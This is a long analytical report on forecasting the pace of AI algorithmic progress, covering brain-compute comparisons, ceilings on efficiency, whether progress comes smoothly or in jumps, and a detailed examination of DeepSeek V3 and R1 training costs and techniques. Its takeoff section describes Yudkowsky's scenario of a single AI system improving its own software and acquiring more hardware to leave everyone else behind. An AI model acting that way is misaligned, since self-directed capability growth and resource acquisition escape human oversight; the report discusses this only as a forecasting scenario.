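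The theory of ideal intelligence doesn't establish how much efficiency is attainable. Genewein and colleagues describe the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence as Universal AI, a formal definition of an ideal agent. No real computer could run that agent exactly, so the definition doesn't show how much compute a practical system needs.

### Comparing training runs with the human brain

In the absence of useful proofs, forecasters point to people, who learn to do expert work on a limited amount of computation. The usual calculation has three steps:

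1. The brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second.
2. Thirty years of learning last about 10^9 seconds.
3. A human lifetime of learning therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 human lifetimes of brain computation. That understates the gap in efficiency, because GPT-4 couldn't do most expert work. The same paper puts the gap at very roughly 100,000-fold by projecting that a future GPT-6 would use 10^29 FLOP and assuming it would match a person. That projection isn't a measurement of the model OpenAI later released under that name. Davidson and Houlden assume 10^28 FLOP for the first system that can do all AI research, which implies a 10,000-fold gap.

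The speed of the brain is very uncertain. The table shows the ratio of training compute to lifetime compute if the true speed is 100 times lower or higher than the usual estimate.

| Brain speed (FLOP per second) | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | First fully automated researcher, 10^28 (assumed) | Projected GPT-6, 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2,100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10^15 | 21 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
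| 10^17 | 0.2 | 100 | 1,000 |

The middle column matches the range that Davidson and Houlden allow, from 100-fold to a million-fold.

One objection is that the calculation leaves out the evolution of the brain. Cotra estimated the computation of all animal brains in history at about 10^41 FLOP, 10^17 times as much as one human lifetime. If finding the brain's learning algorithm required a search anywhere near that large, the lifetime figure would be irrelevant to what researchers can achieve soon. The reply is that the genome is too small to store what an adult knows. Davidson and Houlden put it at no more than about a billion bits. Most of an adult's knowledge must therefore come from learning, so evolution's contribution is mainly a very good learning algorithm, which is also what AI researchers are looking for. The lifetime figure indicates how much computation such an algorithm needs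 to run, but nobody knows how much is needed to find one.

The unit of comparison is also doubtful. A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, and the 10^15 is an estimate of what a computer would need to do equivalent work. Evolution also shaped the brain's learning method and physical structure together, whereas AI researchers must fit their methods to existing chips, which have their own memory-access constraints. A method as efficient as the brain's may exist but not run well on those chips.

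A third objection is that a language model learns far more than any one person. If a model with the skills of 1,000 different specialists took 10^28 FLOP to train, the fair comparison might be 1,000 lifetimes, or 10^27 FLOP, and the ratio would fall from 10,000 to 10. This correction is too large, because every specialist learns the same language and general knowledge. Still, most of the measured gap could come from the model's breadth, and algorithmic progress can't close that part of the gap without making the model know less.

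### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, the midpoint of a range of 9 to 15. Five orders of magnitude come from the 100,000-fold gap between the projected GPT-6 and a human lifetime. The other 4 to 10 are for improvements beyond the brain, and are based on Davidson and Houlden's guesses at seven separate gains.

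| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of the same size | 10x to 100,000x |
| More time on relevant learning | 3x to 10x |
| Better teaching material | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3x to 10x |
| A better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3x to 10x |

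Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives a gain of about 7,000-fold, or nearly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains may overlap.

The first row matters most and has the weakest basis. A rule for Transformers recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has around 10^14 connections and, counting one data point per second, receives 10^9 data points over 30 years. If connections count as parameters, that is about 2 million times less data than the rule recommends. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, or whether one data point per second is a reasonable count. Without this row, the product ranges from about 700-fold to 900 million-fold. Davidson and Houlden also note that gains this large have no precedent, since the largest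 they found in Epoch's records was 100-fold over three years.

The estimate also departs from the usual definition of algorithmic progress by measuring how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, expressed as the extra compute that old methods would have needed. It doesn't imply that developers could train today's models with a trillionth of the compute. Davidson and Houlden think the limit on such savings could be much closer, since nobody could train a human-level system with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. A forecast that extends measured savings at a fixed score may therefore reach its ceiling sooner than a forecast of capability at a fixed compute budget.

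### What a ceiling does to a forecast

Four orders of magnitude (10,000-fold) is the low end of the estimated efficiency gains beyond the brain and one of the ceilings in *GATE*. Progress would reach that limit in 8.4 years at 3x a year, or in 4 years at 10x. If 12 orders of magnitude remained, it would take 25 years at 3x or 12 years at 10x. Cotra's caps allowed two to five orders of magnitude.

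Progress would slow before reaching the ceiling, because researchers would already have made the largest and easiest improvements. Under *GATE*'s rule, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the distance to the ceiling already covered, measured on a logarithmic scale. The table applies this rule to a 10,000-fold ceiling, assuming that research input grows fast enough that the pace would otherwise stay steady.

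| Total gain | Years at a constant 3x | Years starting at 3x, with slowing | Years at a constant 10x | Years starting at 10x, with slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 100x | 4.2 | 5.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000x | 6.3 | 11.6 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 10,000x | 8.4 | Never | 4 | Never |

By the time efficiency has improved 100-fold, a rate of 3x a year has fallen to 1.7x, and a rate of 10x a year to 3.2x. The shape of this slowdown is an assumption, though Genewein and colleagues also expect natural frictions to turn rapid growth into an S-curve well before any hard limit.

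A ceiling would end an acceleration even earlier. Davidson and Houlden assume that returns to research fall by an equal amount with each order of magnitude of efficiency gained, reaching zero at the ceiling. If returns start at 1.2, their median estimate, they fall below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and acceleration stops. If 11 orders of magnitude remain, also their median estimate, an automated research effort would stop accelerating after a gain of about 70-fold. If four remain, it would stop accelerating after a gain of less than 5-fold.

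Over the next few years, the distance to the ceiling matters more if progress is already fast. Under *GATE*'s rule, a rate of 3x a year falls after three years to 2.2x if four orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain, and to 2.7x if 12 remain. A rate of 10x a year falls to 3x with four orders of magnitude remaining and to 6x with 12. The ceiling matters even more for the decade scenarios in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The moderate scenario, a 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, is possible with either ceiling, but the rapid scenario, a billion-fold gain, is possible only with the higher one.

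## Whether progress will come smoothly or in jumps

A forecast for the next few years depends more on the size and frequency of discoveries than on any distant limit to progress. A trend of 3x a year can come from many small improvements or from a few very large ones. Past averages are a good guide to the near future when improvements are small and frequent, but not when they are large and rare.

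### One trend from many discoveries

Dario Amodei describes "compute multipliers" of three sizes, 1.2x, 2x and 10x. Suppose three imaginary fields each improve by about 3x a year on average, through discoveries that arrive at random. Each discovery multiplies efficiency by 1.2 in the first field, 2 in the second and 10 in the third.

| Discoveries | Average gain per year | Single years | Typical error of a two-year forecast |
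|---|---|---|---|
| Six of 1.2x every year | 3.0x | 2.1x to 4.3x in about 70% of years | 2x |
| One of 10x every two years | 3.2x | No gain in 61% of years, 10x in 30%, 100x or more in 9% | 12x |
| Three of 1.2x every year, one of 2x every two years, one of 10x every ten years | 3.1x | Only small discoveries in 55% of years | 4x |

The last column assumes that a forecaster measures the average rate over ten years and extends it for two more. The typical error is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. When events arrive at random, their number varies around its average by about the square root of that average. For the field with six small discoveries a year, the calculation runs as follows:

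1. Two years bring 12 discoveries on average, give or take 3.5.
2. Ten years bring 60, give or take 7.7, so a two-year forecast based on that record is off by another 1.5.
3. The two errors combine to √(3.5² + 1.5²), or 3.8 discoveries, and 1.2^3.8 is about 2.

In the field with only 10x discoveries, researchers make an average of one discovery in two years, give or take one, and the combined error is 1.1 discoveries, or a factor of 10^1.1 (about 13).

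The mixed field is the most realistic of the three. Its 10x discoveries account for a fifth of the progress on a logarithmic scale but about 60% of the variance. There is a 37% chance that ten years pass without one. If that happens, the record shows fairly even growth of 2.4x a year, but the chance of a 10x discovery in the next two years is still 18%. A forecaster who judged the uncertainty from that smooth record would give too narrow a range. Real forecast errors may be somewhat smaller than in the example, because gains tend to shrink for a while after a large discovery.

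### The argument over a sudden takeoff

People were arguing about jumps in AI well before language models. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sorted the possible outcomes by *k*, the return an AI gets from putting its gains back into improving itself. Like *r* in the research equation, *k* has a threshold at 1.

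- With *k* below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the last, and progress fizzles out.
- With *k* slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually, because the whole world economy contributes more to AI research than any single AI does. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description. Hanson's own forecasts had the economy doubling every month to every year, so even this scenario would be very fast.
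- With *k* well above 1, a single AI system improves its own software, acquires more hardware and leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. Each time the physicists pulled a control rod out by six inches, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. When they pulled it out another twelve inches, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Enrico Fermi predicted this change because he understood its cause, whereas someone extending the earlier readings would have predicted another plateau.

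Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to trends in computing. If human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, and then become programs running on those chips, the next doublings take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe these exact numbers, but he thinks faster engineers would push progress above the old trend. The curve is smooth throughout, but a forecaster who extended the 18-month doublings would be badly wrong within three years.

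Smooth progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI goes from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them in about three years, to the side of Mount Everest, which rises gradually but is still terrible to ski down. *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff in this sense, and in 2021 he and Yudkowsky argued over his essay *Takeoff speeds*.

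### A new method as the source of a jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a jump that doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He predicts that language models will never carry out large projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue. He thinks a different learning method, closer to the brain's, will replace them. His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. Its design must be simple enough to fit in a small genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets.

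Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system of this kind, using a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Once the method produces anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow after 0 to 30 person-years of research and within about two years. He argues that language models reach human-level knowledge quickly by imitating text, but that it is then unclear how to improve them much further. A method that doesn't imitate must learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games by playing against itself. Most of the work is then in reaching human level, and further training can take the system past it.

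The main objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but says that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could have been invented years earlier. Neither had a large industry searching for it, whereas AI has a large industry searching for better methods. A related objection is that AI's advantages over people, such as speed, scale and easy copying, would make up for its weaknesses early on, so flawed but useful systems would appear first. Byrnes replies that a gradual path requires some bottleneck that takes years to remove, and he can't see what it would be. Computing power has been such a bottleneck for language models, so his reply depends on his guess that the new method needs very little of it.

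Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines and code editors. But METR tentatively estimates that AI caused most of a near-doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that language models already do more than that. This doesn't affect his claim that a far more efficient method exists.

### Jumps in older technologies

The most systematic evidence on jumps comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. The researchers extended each past trend and counted how many years early a new record arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five years, a jump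 of 95 years.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them over a century. They then judged whether each trend's earlier record was clear enough to show that the new point was a real departure. This left 14 clear jumps of over a century, which came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the 38 trends. The events include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

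These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for areas where they expected jumps. The results also depend on the curve they assumed. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century ship about five times as heavy as any before it, was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the earlier ships better.

The number of jumps also depends on what is measured. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for other measures. Nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of times as powerful by weight as earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same effect. The compute needed for a fixed AI score is closer to a cost than to a product feature, so there is reason to expect fewer jumps in it.

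The study's threshold for a jump, ten years of progress at once, is also too high for most forecasts of algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold gain, so a sudden 10x discovery, worth about two years, would not count as a jump. AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared, though it had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet. These findings don't rule out discoveries large enough to make a two-year forecast badly wrong.

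Grace also describes how steady improvement can produce a sudden break. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. She had expected jumps in narrow trends to average out in broader ones, but points out that a fast-growing narrow trend can also create a sharp corner in a broader trend by overtaking it.

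### Why the record of language models looks smooth

One discovery, the replacement of recurrent networks with the Transformer, accounts for about 70% (on a logarithmic scale) of the algorithmic improvement in language models up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their ablations. The trend over those years still looked steady, partly because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so the 2017 discovery kept adding to measured progress.

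Growth in compute may also have determined when researchers made some discoveries. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that researchers corrected the balance between model size and training text in 2022, soon after the mistake began to matter. The mistake would have mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. If many discoveries follow this pattern, steady growth in compute produces a steady stream of them, and discoveries would come less evenly if compute stopped growing.

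In the same essay, Byrnes connects this history to the dispute over jumps. One view is that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a method allows, so large gains require a new method. The other is that thousands of person-years of further work will improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude. He thinks language models fit the first view better, but calls this weak evidence.

Competition smooths the record further, since most trends track the best model from any company. If a laboratory that is a third as efficient as the leader discovers a 10x improvement, the frontier advances only 3.3x. When the leader finds nothing for a year, a rival's discovery can keep the trend going. Companies also release several improvements in one model, so outsiders see only the combined gain.

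The arrival of reasoning models is the best recent test of whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps. Epoch AI found both a one-off rise and a steeper trend. To check that more frequent releases weren't creating these patterns, it prepared the data in four ways, one of which drew straight lines between record-setting models. Both findings held in all four.

The acceleration on Epoch's scale was not a jump by AI Impacts' definition, which requires an advance worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. If the older trend was about 5 points a year, a third of the later pace, the whole difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) would be worth only four years. The acceleration does resemble a pattern that Grace noticed, in which 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate also had a jump at the time of a change. For example, a ceramic superconductor discovered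 in 1987 was 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. For a forecaster, the lasting change in slope matters more than the jump, because its effect grows every year.

### What each view implies for a forecast's range

If progress consists of many small improvements, a two-year forecast should usually be right to within a factor of about 2. A single change that cut the compute needed by 10x at a fixed scale and with fixed data would count against this view, and so would several years in a row of progress far outside the range of 2x to 4x per year.

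If a few large discoveries matter as well, the forecast range should be wider and lopsided. In the mixed example, a forecast based on the long-run average is a gain of about 9x over two years. In 82% of two-year periods, no 10x discovery arrives and the typical gain is 6x, but a period with one brings about 60x. The forecast is usually a little too high and occasionally far too low. It would count against this view if tests on several new generations of models found no single change that saved more than 2x.

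If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the range of forecasts should extend to higher rates of progress as AI does more of the research. Efficiency doublings that took longer and longer even as AI's share of the work rose would be evidence against it. Christiano thinks growth could become very fast, but he expects this to happen in the economy before superhuman AI appears. Superhuman AI appearing while the economy was still growing at its ordinary rate would refute his view.

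Byrnes's view adds the separate possibility of a jump that no trend in language models can measure. If GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP stands for the training runs of 2022, his guess implies that about 2 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough for human-level AI. That is nearly 500,000 times less than Davidson and Houlden assume for the first system that can do all AI research, a difference equal to about 12 years of progress at 3x a year. In 2025 Byrnes expected human-level AI in "probably 5–25 years". If the chance is spread evenly over that period, there is about a 10% chance of such a jump in each two-year period from 2030 onwards, and the range for the years before then needs little adjustment.

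A language model that founded and ran a billion-dollar company without help would refute Byrnes's prediction about current methods. A new method that needed years of work and huge training runs to overtake language models would count against the predicted sudden jump. Early signs of a jump may be visible outside the record of frontier systems. Grace argues that anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. The AI equivalent would be measuring how quickly rival learning methods improve on small problems while still far behind language models.

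## What DeepSeek-V3 and R1 showed about the pace of progress

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download both. V3 scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million. In January 2025, many commentators thought these releases showed a jump in algorithmic progress.

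Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Some people concluded that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and others that AI companies would soon need far fewer chips. A Brookings commentary published that month, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), argued that US limits on chip sales might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with less computing power.

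### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek published its training cost estimate for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and its estimate for R1 months later, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It calculated both by multiplying chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800, which has slower chip-to-chip connections than the H100.

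| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

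The first three rows add up to the widely cited $5.576 million. At $3 per GPU-hour, they would come to $8.4 million. The sum leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek wrote, earlier research and test runs. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. American companies also spend far more on research than on any one training run, so the billions usually cited for them should be compared with DeepSeek's whole budget. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars.

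Some sceptics suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checks the reported cost by estimating the computation required. Training takes about 6 operations per token for each parameter in use, so 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, DeepSeek's chips could have done that in about a quarter of the reported time, so the reported time is, if anything, long. Much of the remaining time was probably spent moving data between chips.

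Epoch AI's early estimate of the cost of going from V3 to R1 was $1 million, more than three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL) took less than 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. If the chips ran about as efficiently in both stages, this supports the lower of the published estimates of RL's share of compute.

R1's low price also misled people. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI attributes most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin.

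### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, each token passes through 8 of 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one that all tokens share. Processing a token therefore takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would in a conventional model of the same size. The saving over a conventional model of equal quality is much smaller, perhaps the 2x or 3x that Byrnes credits to such designs, because a conventional model of V3's size would be better than V3.

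Mixture-of-experts models run inefficiently if a few experts get most of the tokens while the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small positive or negative bias to each expert's score, which affects only which experts the model picks, and adjusts the bias after every training step.

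**Multi-head latent attention** saves memory when the model runs. A Transformer stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, and in long texts this store fills the chip's memory. V3 instead stores one short summary per token and expands it when needed. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Qwen 2.5 and 516 for Llama 3.1. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama 3.1. The method requires more arithmetic, though. Attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, needs as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens in V3, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B.

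**Multi-token prediction** gives the model more to learn from the same text by training an add-on to predict a token beyond the next one. DeepSeek found that this raised benchmark scores. After training, developers can discard the add-on or use it to draft tokens that the main model checks, which generates text faster. DeepSeek used it this way to speed up the production of R1's practice solutions.

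With **low-precision training**, chips do most of their multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. This can cause rounding errors, because one unusually large number can force all the others in its group onto too coarse a scale. To limit these errors, DeepSeek scales numbers in small groups of 128 and regularly moves running totals into a 32-bit format. In tests on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

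The usual reinforcement-learning method trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The method DeepSeek used for R1 drops this second model and compares each answer with other answers to the same question. In a test on a small model, the usual method nearly caught up after careful tuning, so DeepSeek's method mainly saves computing and effort. DeepSeek applied it to the pretrained V3 without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. The resulting R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for V3. R1, which adds readable examples and another round of reinforcement learning, reached 79.8%.

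Most of these ideas were older than V3:

| Technique | Earlier work | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Designs by other groups from 2017 onwards | Smaller experts, then balancing without a penalty in V3 |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek's own V2, June 2024 | Little change in V3 |
| Multi-token prediction | A 2024 paper by another group | Predicting the extra tokens in sequence |
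| Low-precision training | Smaller trials | First success on a very large model, by DeepSeek's account |
| Reinforcement learning by comparing answers | DeepSeek's own work on mathematics, 2024 | Use at large scale, without worked examples first |

Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, also credit the way DeepSeek designed its software around its chips. In V3, moving data between chips took about as long as the arithmetic, so the engineers arranged for both to happen at once. Like 8-bit arithmetic, this saves chip-hours but not FLOP, so it would not appear in a trend measured in FLOP.

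### Where the trend says V3 should fall

V3's training compute was close to what the trend of 3x a year would predict from GPT-4. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, 21 months before V3's release in December 2024, and used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 6.4 times as much as V3. At 3x a year, the expected reduction over 21 months is 3^(21/12), or 6.8x. The table repeats the calculation for two of Meta's models, using Epoch AI's rounded comparisons of their compute with V3's.

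| Earlier model | Months before V3 | Actual saving | Expected at 3x a year | At 4x | At 10x | Yearly rate implied by the actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 6.4x | 6.8x | 11x | 56x | 2.9x |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 2x | 2.1x | 2.5x | 4.6x | 2.8x |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 10x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.6x | 250x |

The first two rows understate progress because V3 was clearly better than both GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. If matching V3 with GPT-4's methods would have taken twice GPT-4's compute, the implied rate rises from 2.9x to 4.3x a year. If it would have taken four times as much, the rate is 6.4x. A rate of 10x a year would require almost nine times GPT-4's compute, or 2.3 times Llama 3 70B's in the other comparison. The two comparisons are consistent with rates from about 3x to 10x a year, depending on how much better one judges V3 to be.

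The third row, which drove much of the excitement, gives an implausibly high rate. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* also finds that V3 used less than a tenth as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1 405B, whose performance it matched or exceeded. But Llama was a poor example of what was possible in July 2024, because it used none of the savings from mixture-of-experts designs that other developers had already published. A reader commenting on MIRI's catch-up estimate groups Llama with Grok 3 as models whose developers made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of computing. The short interval between Llama and V3 also magnifies the effect of any such weakness on the estimated rate, as it did for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

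### Amodei's and Epoch AI's readings

Amodei compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier. His argument runs as follows:

1. If costs fall about 4x a year, a model of the same quality should have become 3 to 4 times cheaper.
2. V3 was somewhat worse than the leading American models, by a margin he put at a factor of 2 in compute, which he considered generous to DeepSeek.
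3. A model that much worse should cost about 8 times less, so a cost of that order would be "on trend".

If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about 4 to 9 times as much as V3. By the same steps, the expected ratio is 5 to 6 at a rate of 3x a year, 6 to 8 at 4x and 11 to 20 at 10x. V3's cost fits a rate of 3x or 4x, but is too high for 10x. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best. He was defending export controls and competing with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check his cost figure or his factor of 2. His dollar costs also reflect cheaper chips and better engineering, which the FLOP comparison leaves out. Still, the GPT-4 comparison gives a similar answer without Anthropic's numbers.

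Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* calls V3's improvement impressive but not highly unusual, given a trend of about 3x a year. It illustrates this by comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, the comparison that fits the trend worst. Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency supports the conclusion better. If that estimate is right, V3 gave the public a detailed look at efficiency others had already reached in private.

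Epoch AI also argues that cheaper training will not reduce demand for chips, because V3's main innovations still help in larger runs and so make training larger models more attractive. Spending on computing rose as a share of the American economy while prices collapsed, reached about 1% of output in 2000, and fell once the market was saturated. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid a similar fall as long as better models open up new uses, above all the automation of labour. So far, the claim about larger training runs has held at Anthropic, where METR found that training compute kept growing at its earlier pace into 2026.

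### The case for faster progress or a smaller role for chips

V3 could still be a sign that progress is faster than the older 3x figure. But its saving against Llama 3.1 405B is catch-up progress, the kind MIRI estimated at 16x to 60x a year, and is much weaker evidence of how fast the most efficient companies improve.

Another reading is that ingenuity can replace computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and V3. He concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Some of the innovations would have been possible even under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or a cap of eight H100 chips. However, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required doubled each year.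 Inventing a method can also take much less compute than showing that it works in a very large run, as DeepSeek did with 8-bit training.

DeepSeek is weak evidence that AI can progress without many chips. Amodei guesses from the reported numbers that it had between a third and a half as many chips as the major American companies. He attributes its results to talented engineers and denies that export controls forced the company to innovate.

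### Distillation as a rival explanation

If DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, part of its saving came from compute that OpenAI had paid for. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) recounts press reports from January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected R1 was trained this way. Amodei took no position and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training for the sake of argument.

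DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pretraining. The worked reasoning in V3's post-training data came from DeepSeek's own R1 series.

DeepSeek's account of how its models learned to reason is plausible. OpenAI showed users only o1's final answers and not its chain of thought, so copying its reasoning directly would have been hard. R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of Amodei's essay, a reader criticises him for passing over R1-Zero and quotes the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who thought it much more important than R1.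 But reinforcement learning works only if the base model sometimes finds a right answer, and V3, the base model for R1-Zero, could have picked up some of that ability from text generated by other companies' models.

R1's low cost doesn't rule out distillation from another developer's model. In one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained V3 on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI estimates that these contained 6.4 billion tokens, equal to 0.04% of the text used to pretrain V3. That was enough to turn the base model into a competent reasoner, so a few billion tokens from another developer's model could matter a great deal. DeepSeek published the models but not the training data, and outsiders can't tell from the weights whether it used such tokens.

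Benchmark scores are also open to doubt, because web text can contain the test questions. DeepSeek removed about six million documents that overlapped with mathematics tests, but says that reworded questions may have survived. On China's 2024 high-school mathematics olympiad, which took place after V3's training data ends, V3 solved 43% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 11%. V3's mathematical ability therefore did not come only from memorizing test questions, though this result doesn't show where else it came from.

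### Later models and the size of the lag

Several companies could build good reasoning models cheaply at the time, but Amodei expected this to change quickly because each would soon spend much more on reinforcement learning. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he also predicted that several companies would soon produce models of V3's quality at low cost.

DeepSeek kept most of V3's design in its 2026 model V4, which still uses mixture of experts and multi-token prediction, according to the technical overview *DeepSeek V4*. The main additions are two forms of compressed attention for long texts and a new way of passing information between layers, meant to keep very large training runs stable. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* places these among a series of 2026 changes, most of which look like small tweaks on a diagram, though some are intricate. This continuity favours the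 view that V3 was one step in a run of improvements, but measuring the rate of progress again would require V4's training compute and a comparable earlier model.

The gap between open models and the frontier is another measure of the pace of progress. Around the time of R1's release, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency, while Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. The gap also varied by skill. V3 scored 39% on AIME against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16%, but 42% against 51% on real software repairs.

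The faster algorithms improve, the more extra compute a company needs to make up for a given lag. At 4x a year, a company six months behind needs twice the leader's compute to match its results, and at 10x it needs about three times as much. If the leader's pace doubles, as METR estimates Anthropic's did, and the follower's stays the same, a six-month lag grows to nine months within a year. If the lag stayed at six months, the follower must have sped up too, either through its own research or by learning from the leader's models.

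## Whether secrecy at AI companies slows the field

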